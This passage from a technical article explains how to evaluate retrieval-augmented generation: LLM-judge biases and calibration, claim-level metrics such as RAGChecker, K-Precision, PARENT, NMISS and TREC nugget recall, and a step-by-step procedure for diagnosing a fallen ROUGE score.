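Graders shouldn't know which answer came from the system with retrieval. *BiasScope* (2026) lists a bias in which judges rate the same text differently when told it is a revised or improved version, and a label such as "with retrieval" could have a similar effect. But hiding names doesn't remove self-preference. Ansari and colleagues measured a bias of 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown, on the same 200 questions. Graders can also recognize the system from the content of its answers. In the oral-cancer study, experts could nearly always tell which answers had used the guideline. Removing citations and giving all answers the same formatting helps when grading quality. The support check can then use the original version.

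Telling the judge to ignore length does very little. When Hou and colleagues added such an instruction, at least 97% of the verdicts stayed the same. For most of its bias tests, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* instead used only pairs in which the rejected answer was at most twice as long as the preferred one. A developer can also ask both systems for answers of the same length, or estimate the effect of length statistically and subtract it. Equal lengths can hide a real benefit if retrieval was meant to provide more information, so it helps to report results with and without the control.

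A rubric, or list of grading criteria, made little difference to self-preference in the medical tests, where the bias was 1.22 places with a rubric and 1.26 without one.

Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families, which should dilute any one family's preference. A panel can't remove an error that its members share. In the repair study, the three judges wrongly flagged 74.4%, 78.4% and 97.7% of the clean original answers. However those errors overlapped, a majority vote would have flagged at least 75% of these clean answers.

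**Human calibration in each condition.** People label a random sample of answers from each system, and the evaluator uses their labels to estimate the judge's recall and false-alarm rate for each one. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives

t = (reported rate − f) / (R − f)

In the invented example, this corrects the reported 22% and 30% to 20% for both systems. Calibrating only once, on the baseline's answers, would have corrected the first figure but changed the second to 29%.

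The samples have to be fairly large. If people label 125 answers from the system with retrieval and find 100 of them clean, a false-alarm rate of 15% measured on those 100 has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and the corrected hallucination rate has an error of about that size. Calibration also doesn't work for a judge that flags nearly everything. For Gemma on the original answers in the repair study, R − f was about 0.02, so the correction would multiply any error in the reported rate by more than 50.

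## Measures that separate supported additions from invented ones

A well-calibrated judge produces a usable faithfulness score, and ROUGE or BERTScore measures an answer's similarity to the reference answer. Even together, these scores don't show how many of the answer's additions are supported. To find out, the evaluator has to check whether each claim is in the reference answer and whether the evidence set supports it.

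### Two questions about every claim

Suppose that someone asks for a longer account of the bridge. The reference answer has six claims, and a system with retrieval writes an answer with ten:

| | Evidence supports the claim | Evidence doesn't support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the reference | 4 | 1 |
| Not in the reference | 3 | 2 |

The four claims in both texts include the opening year. The three supported additions include the eight years of construction. The claim found only in the reference might be the engineer's name, which the reference writer knew but no document mentions. The last two claims are invented additions, such as a construction cost.

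Five of the ten claims agree with the reference, so precision against the reference is 5/10. The evidence supports seven, so faithfulness is 7/10. Precision does not distinguish the three supported additions from the two invented ones, so it would still be 5/10 if all five additions had support or if none did. ROUGE precision has the same limitation.

Each claim needs to be labeled both for whether it is in the reference and for whether it has support, because the two overall scores don't determine how many additions are supported and how many are invented. For example, an answer might make ten claims, of which five are in the reference and seven have support. If *x* claims are in the reference and also have support, the answer has 7 − *x* supported additions and *x* − 2 invented ones, where *x* can be anything from 2 to 5. The answer could therefore have five supported additions and no invented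 ones, or two supported and three invented.

Now add a baseline without retrieval that makes only five claims, and check both answers against the same evidence:

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the reference, with support | 3 | 4 |
| Supported additions | 0 | 3 |
| In the reference only | 1 | 1 |
| Invented additions | 1 | 2 |
| Precision against the reference | 0.80 | 0.50 |
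| Recall of the reference's six claims | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The longer answer's F1 is a tenth lower and its faithfulness is a tenth higher, but it also has two invented additions instead of one. It is better only if the extra supported claims are useful enough to the reader to justify the second invented addition.

### RAGChecker

Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGCHECKER*, present software that gives each claim both labels. A language model splits the answer and the reference into claims, then compares the answer's claims with the reference and with the retrieved passages. It also looks for the reference's claims in the answer, which gives recall. For the ten claims above, the main scores would be:

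| RAGChecker score | Claims counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | in the reference, with or without support | 5/10 |
| Faithfulness | supported, in the reference or not | 7/10 |
| Noise sensitivity | supported additions | 3/10 |
| Self-knowledge | in the reference only | 1/10 |
| Hallucination | invented additions | 2/10 |

The hallucination score is lower than one minus faithfulness (3/10) because it exempts the unsupported claim that the reference happens to contain.

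Ru and colleagues tested eight systems, combining two search methods with four language models, on 4,162 questions from ten fields. Their averages imply that the retrieved passages supported between 78% and 92% of the claims in the systems' answers that were missing from the reference. For these systems, low precision against the reference mostly reflected supported additions.

The questions about recreation show what precision can hide. One of them asks why so many American spy films are set in Europe. GPT-4 answered all 500 using passages from the BM25 keyword search, and again using passages from an embedding search, E5-Mistral:

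| Share of claims | BM25 | E5-Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the reference, with support | 57.7% | 60.9% |
| Supported additions | 26.0% | 31.9% |
| In the reference only | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Invented additions | 11.1% | 5.7% |
| *Precision against the reference* | 62.9% | 62.4% |
| *Faithfulness* | 83.7% | 92.8% |

The share of invented additions almost halved, but supported additions replaced them, and precision fell by half a point. Part of the shift from invented to supported additions may come from differences in the evidence, because the software checked each system's answers against that system's own passages.

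The additions that "noise sensitivity" counts may be useful, despite the metric's name. Ru and colleagues treat the reference as a complete and correct answer, so they class every claim outside it as incorrect. But for most of their benchmark, GPT-4 wrote the references by expanding short human answers, and such references can easily leave out something useful that a passage contains. It is safer to read the score as the share of supported additions and to judge their relevance separately.

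RAGChecker separately reports additions from passages that also contain at least one claim from the reference. For GPT-4 with E5-Mistral, these made up 28.9% of all claims, while additions from passages with no reference claims made up 3.5%. Most additions therefore came from passages about the right subject, though such passages can still contain details that nobody asked for.

The smaller cells are also the least reliable. Llama 3 70B did both the splitting and the checking, and on a hallucination benchmark it labelled 72% of claims correctly when the context was noisy and 78% when it was accurate. A checker that makes so many mistakes can't reliably measure a share of 1.5%. A current model would probably do better. The scores also don't distinguish a contradicted claim from one that the passages don't mention.

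Ru and colleagues compared RAGChecker with human preferences on 280 pairs of answers. Its correlation with people's overall judgment was 0.62, against 0.43 for ROUGE-L and 0.34 for BERTScore, and the two annotators' judgments correlated at 0.70. This is good evidence for comparing claims instead of words, but weak evidence that the software sorts additions correctly, because the annotators judged correctness and completeness, not whether additions had support. They also had notes in which GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference.

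### Word counts that include the evidence

Checking claims takes many calls to a language model. Several scores need less computation because they count matching words, as ROUGE does. Unlike ROUGE, they compare the answer with the evidence, either alone or together with the reference.

Adlakha and colleagues proposed K-Precision, where K stands for the knowledge supplied to the model:

K-Precision = (words of the answer that also occur in the knowledge) / (all words of the answer)

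They preferred it to Knowledge F1, which also lowers the score when an answer leaves out parts of the passage, even though a good answer usually needs only a small part.

Suppose the source document reads "The bridge opened in 1932" and the retrieved passage reads "Construction of the bridge took eight years". Answer B ("The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of construction") scores 0.90 because nine of its ten words appear in these texts. Answer C, with "three" instead of "eight", scores 0.80. The supported answer ranks higher, but a small change to the passage can remove the difference. If the passage reads "Construction of the bridge, which has three arches, took eight years", the word "three" counts as a match and both answers score 0.90. The supported answer "After eight years of construction, the crossing was inaugurated in 1932" scores only 0.64, because four of its eleven words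 are not in the texts. Word overlap therefore doesn't establish support, and a passage of several hundred words contains many numbers and names that an invented answer could match by accident.

K-Precision still did fairly well in a test on 544 answers, where its rank correlation with human labels for support was 0.50. A GPT-4 judge reached 0.55, a GPT-3.5 judge 0.24 and Knowledge F1 −0.10. The annotators found 85.3% of the answers fully supported, 9% partly supported and 5.7% unsupported. The partly supported answers tended to follow the passage's wording but change a detail, as answer C does, so K-Precision probably misses many of them. Adlakha and colleagues also warn that a model can get a high K-Precision score by copying everything in its prompt.

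A low K-Precision score doesn't measure how much of an answer is invented. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 scored 65.5% and Flan-T5 scored 94.0%. Much of that gap may come from wording, since GPT-3.5 puts facts into full sentences of its own, while Flan-T5 usually gives very short answers.

K-Precision ignores the reference. An older score, PARENT, uses both the reference and the source. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* for programs that turn a table of data into a sentence. An n-gram in the answer gets full credit if it occurs in the reference. Otherwise, it gets partial credit equal to the estimated probability that the table supports it. The simplest estimate is the share of the n-gram's words that occur in the table. Applied to the ten claims, this rule would credit all but the two invented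 additions.

PARENT also adjusts recall by giving little weight to parts of the reference that the table doesn't support. An answer's score therefore drops only slightly if it omits a fact the model wasn't given, such as the engineer's name in the bridge example.

Their opening example is a table about Michael Dahlquist, a drummer born in Seattle. The reference calls him a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, which the table doesn't mention. One candidate sentence invents a band and the other adds his home city from the table:

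| Ending of the sentence | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "...in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| "...from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU and ROUGE score the invented addition higher than the supported one, while PARENT scores it lower. PARENT also agreed with human judgments better than BLEU and ROUGE did across the systems that Dhingra and colleagues tested. But tables are an easy case because they are short and nearly every word in them is a fact. A word match with a long passage is much weaker evidence that an addition is supported.

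### NMISS

Priola applied a similar idea to retrieved text with the Negative Missing Information Scoring System (NMISS), which adjusts an existing score such as ROUGE. Let P be the answer's words that match the reference, and A the remaining words that occur in the retrieved context. Then

NMISS = max( f_ref , (|P| × f_ref + |A| × f_cxt) / (|P| + |A|) )

where f_ref is the ordinary score against the reference and f_cxt is the score of the leftover words against the context. |P| and |A| are the numbers of words in each group.

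Answers B and C both have a ROUGE-1 precision of 0.50, with five matched words and five left over. If f_cxt is the share of leftover words that occur in the first version of the passage, it is four of five for B, and NMISS is (5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.8) / 9 = 0.63. For C it is three of five, and NMISS is (5 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.6) / 8 = 0.54. B now scores higher than C, as it should. But C's score also rises, because "years", "of" and "construction" are in the passage, even though C uses them in a false claim. If the passage mentions three arches, C also gets 0.63.

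Because of the maximum in its formula, NMISS can never be lower than the original score. Priola included the maximum so that a long context wouldn't lower scores. However, an answer whose additions are all invented also keeps its original score, and the average is almost certain to rise. The higher scores Priola reports for the models therefore can't show by themselves that NMISS measures quality better, and Priola doesn't compare them with human judgments of support.

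The results for Llama 2 suggest that much of the credit comes from scattered words. On the easiest questions about health, its ROUGE-1 precision rose from 0.201 to 0.342 with NMISS, while its ROUGE-2 precision stayed at 0.131. On the hardest, ROUGE-1 precision rose from 0.156 to 0.301 and ROUGE-2 precision from 0.075 to 0.076. If Llama 2 had been repeating phrases from the articles, some word pairs should have matched as well. Priola attributes the difference to word pairs being less sensitive to extra context. That may be part of the reason, since removing the matched words from an answer also breaks up pairs. But common words such as articles and prepositions appear in almost any passage of several hundred words, and NMISS counts them like any other words.

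One of Priola's own examples shows a further problem. Someone asks how to prevent influenza, and the search returns passages about a different epidemic. The instructions tell the model to say it can't help if the context lacks the answer, and the reference answer is exactly that refusal. The model refuses, but then adds that the passages recommend distancing, masks and hand hygiene, which are useful against disease in general. This addition can raise the NMISS score because its words are in the context. But the model was supposed to stop after refusing, and the passages don't support the step from that epidemic to influenza, even though some readers might welcome the advice.

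### Counting the facts that an answer needs

A nugget is a short statement of one fact that a good answer should contain. Assessors or a language model usually write the nuggets after reading relevant documents, so the nuggets can include facts that the writer of a single reference answer would have left out.

Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe how this works at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST. Each nugget is either "vital", meaning that a good answer must contain it, or "okay", meaning that it is helpful but not essential. For a request about sport and society, one vital nugget was that athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial. The main score is a recall, which *UiS-IAI@LiveRAG* (2025) writes out:

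strict vital recall = (vital nuggets that the answer fully contains) / (all vital nuggets)

A lenient version counts both kinds of nugget, as *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* (2026) explains. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes earlier work that graded importance more finely than two labels allow, by combining several assessors' ratings.

For the bridge, suppose the opening year is labeled "vital" and the construction time "okay". Answers B and C both have a strict vital recall of 1/1, and answer A has 0/1. The lenient count separates B (2/2) from C (1/2). "The bridge took eight years to build" has a strict vital recall of zero, which is correct because it gives the retrieved fact instead of the opening year.

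Nugget coverage doesn't test whether the rest of the answer is true. If no nugget mentions the construction time, B and C score the same again. (TREC's wording can mislead here. When its assessors write that an answer "supports" a nugget, they mean that the answer contains it, not that a document backs it up.)

TREC therefore checks the evidence separately. An assessor compares each sentence with the first document it cites and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The total divided by the number of citations checked is the weighted precision, and the total divided by the number of sentences is the weighted recall. In one example from the track, an answer has one partially supported sentence, one fully supported sentence and one sentence without a citation, so its precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and its recall is 1.5/3 = 0.50. This procedure is rather coarse for studying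 additions, because a sentence without a citation counts as unsupported even if a retrieved passage confirms it, and answer C would get 0.5 for being half right.

In *CFDA at TREC 2025 Retrieval-Augmented Generation Track (RAG)*, Wu, Ko and colleagues also measure both the share of nuggets covered and the share of sentences that the cited text supports. A language model grades each nugget and sentence from 1 to 5, and the evaluator chooses the grade at which a nugget counts as covered or a sentence as supported, so scores are comparable only at the same threshold.

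A system paper from July 2026 shows nugget coverage and ROUGE-L disagreeing. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG*, entered several versions of one system in a shared evaluation with 47 requests. Each request came with ten scientific documents, and GPT-5.4 mini wrote answers of up to five sentences. The versions differed in how they split the documents and chose evidence:

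| Version | ROUGE-L F1 | Nugget coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Splits documents where the topic shifts | 0.167 | 0.292 |
| Splits by length, then reranks sentences | 0.157 | 0.367 |
| First control | 0.155 | 0.338 |
| Second control | 0.147 | 0.334 |
| Organisers' simple baseline | 0.082 | 0.124 |

The version with the highest ROUGE-L covered about 29% of the nuggets, while the version with the highest coverage, about 37%, had a ROUGE-L 0.010 lower. The two controls used the same effective settings, so the differences between them show roughly how much the scores vary when the settings don't change. They differed by 0.008 in ROUGE-L, nearly as much as the first two versions, but by only 0.4 percentage points in coverage, compared with 7.5 for the first two versions. This suggests that nugget coverage distinguished the first two versions and ROUGE-L did not, although the evidence is limited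 to one pair of controls and 47 requests. The simple baseline scored far lower on both measures.

Coverage can also be gamed. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Insider Knowledge* that nugget scores can become inflated when developers know or can predict the nuggets.

### When the lower score is right

An overlap score such as ROUGE may fall because the additions are padding or have displaced something the reader needed. A developer who dismisses every fall as an artefact will miss both problems.

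Displacement is easier to detect, because it lowers recall and the coverage of vital facts. It is a particular risk when answers have a length limit, such as the 400 words allowed at TREC, because each added sentence leaves less room for other content. RAGChecker can help locate the fault with "context utilization", which takes the reference claims found in the retrieved passages and measures what share of them also appear in the answer. For GPT-4 with E5-Mistral it was 60.4%, so the model left out about two fifths of the reference content that the search had found. If a missing fact was in the passages, the developer should look at the prompt or the model; otherwise, the search is at fault.

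Padding that the passages support is harder to catch. If someone asks for one sentence on the bridge's history and the answer adds the colour of its paint, a passage may well support the addition, and recall won't fall. ROUGE precision will fall, and here the lower score is deserved, but precision would have fallen in the same way if the answer had added the eight years of construction.

Two of the measures that Dietz and colleagues use come closer:

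relevant sentences = (sentences that contain a nugget) / (all sentences)

nugget density = (nuggets covered) / (all sentences)

Suppose an answer without retrieval has four sentences, three of which contain one nugget each, and the answer with retrieval has ten sentences, five of which contain one nugget each. The second answer covers two more required facts, but the share of relevant sentences and the nugget density both fall from 0.75 to 0.50. The other five sentences aren't necessarily padding, because a nugget list can be incomplete, just as a reference answer can. A list drawn from many documents should omit less than one person's reference answer, but only a reader can judge whether a sentence outside the list is worth including.

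A stricter prompt won't necessarily remove the padding. Ru and colleagues prompted models to stay faithful to the documents and use as much relevant information as possible. The models used more of what the reference contained, with context utilization rising from 59.2% to 63.7%, but the share of supported additions also rose, from 35.4% to 38.1%.

### A procedure for a score that has fallen

When an overlap score falls after a developer adds retrieval, four checks in this order will usually find the reason:

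1. Split the score into precision and recall, using the same reference answers for both systems. A fall in precision alone points to added text, and a fall in recall to lost wording or content.
2. Check the required facts. Someone lists the vital facts for each request from the documents, before reading either system's answers, and counts how many each answer contains. If recall has fallen but this count hasn't, the model has probably just reworded its answers. If the count has fallen too, the answers have become worse in a way that matters, however well supported the additions are.
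3. Collect the claims that are not in the reference and check each one against the evidence, with the same evidence set for both systems. Report the numbers of supported and invented additions per answer as well as their shares.
4. Judge the relevance of the supported additions. Graders who don't know which system wrote an answer decide whether the person who made the request would miss the addition if someone deleted it.

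In the example with ten claims, precision fell from 0.80 to 0.50 and recall rose from 0.67 to 0.83, so the answer got longer. Suppose three of the reference's six claims are vital, and the baseline included two of them while the answer with retrieval includes all three. In the third check, the answer with retrieval has three supported additions and two invented ones, while the baseline had no supported additions and one invented one. If the graders consider two of the three supported additions relevant, retrieval has added one vital fact, two useful details, one irrelevant detail and one more invented claim. That may be a good trade for a visitor's guide to the bridge, but in advice on a drug dose, one more invented claim could outweigh everything else.

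Software can do the first check on every answer. The others take longer, so most evaluators will need to use a random sample. Reading the answers whose scores fell furthest finds faults quickly, but it can't show how common those faults are. A sample of 50 answers with five additions each gives 250 claims to check. If 60% of them have support, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, or more if invented claims cluster in the same answers, as they did in the legal tests by Das and colleagues.
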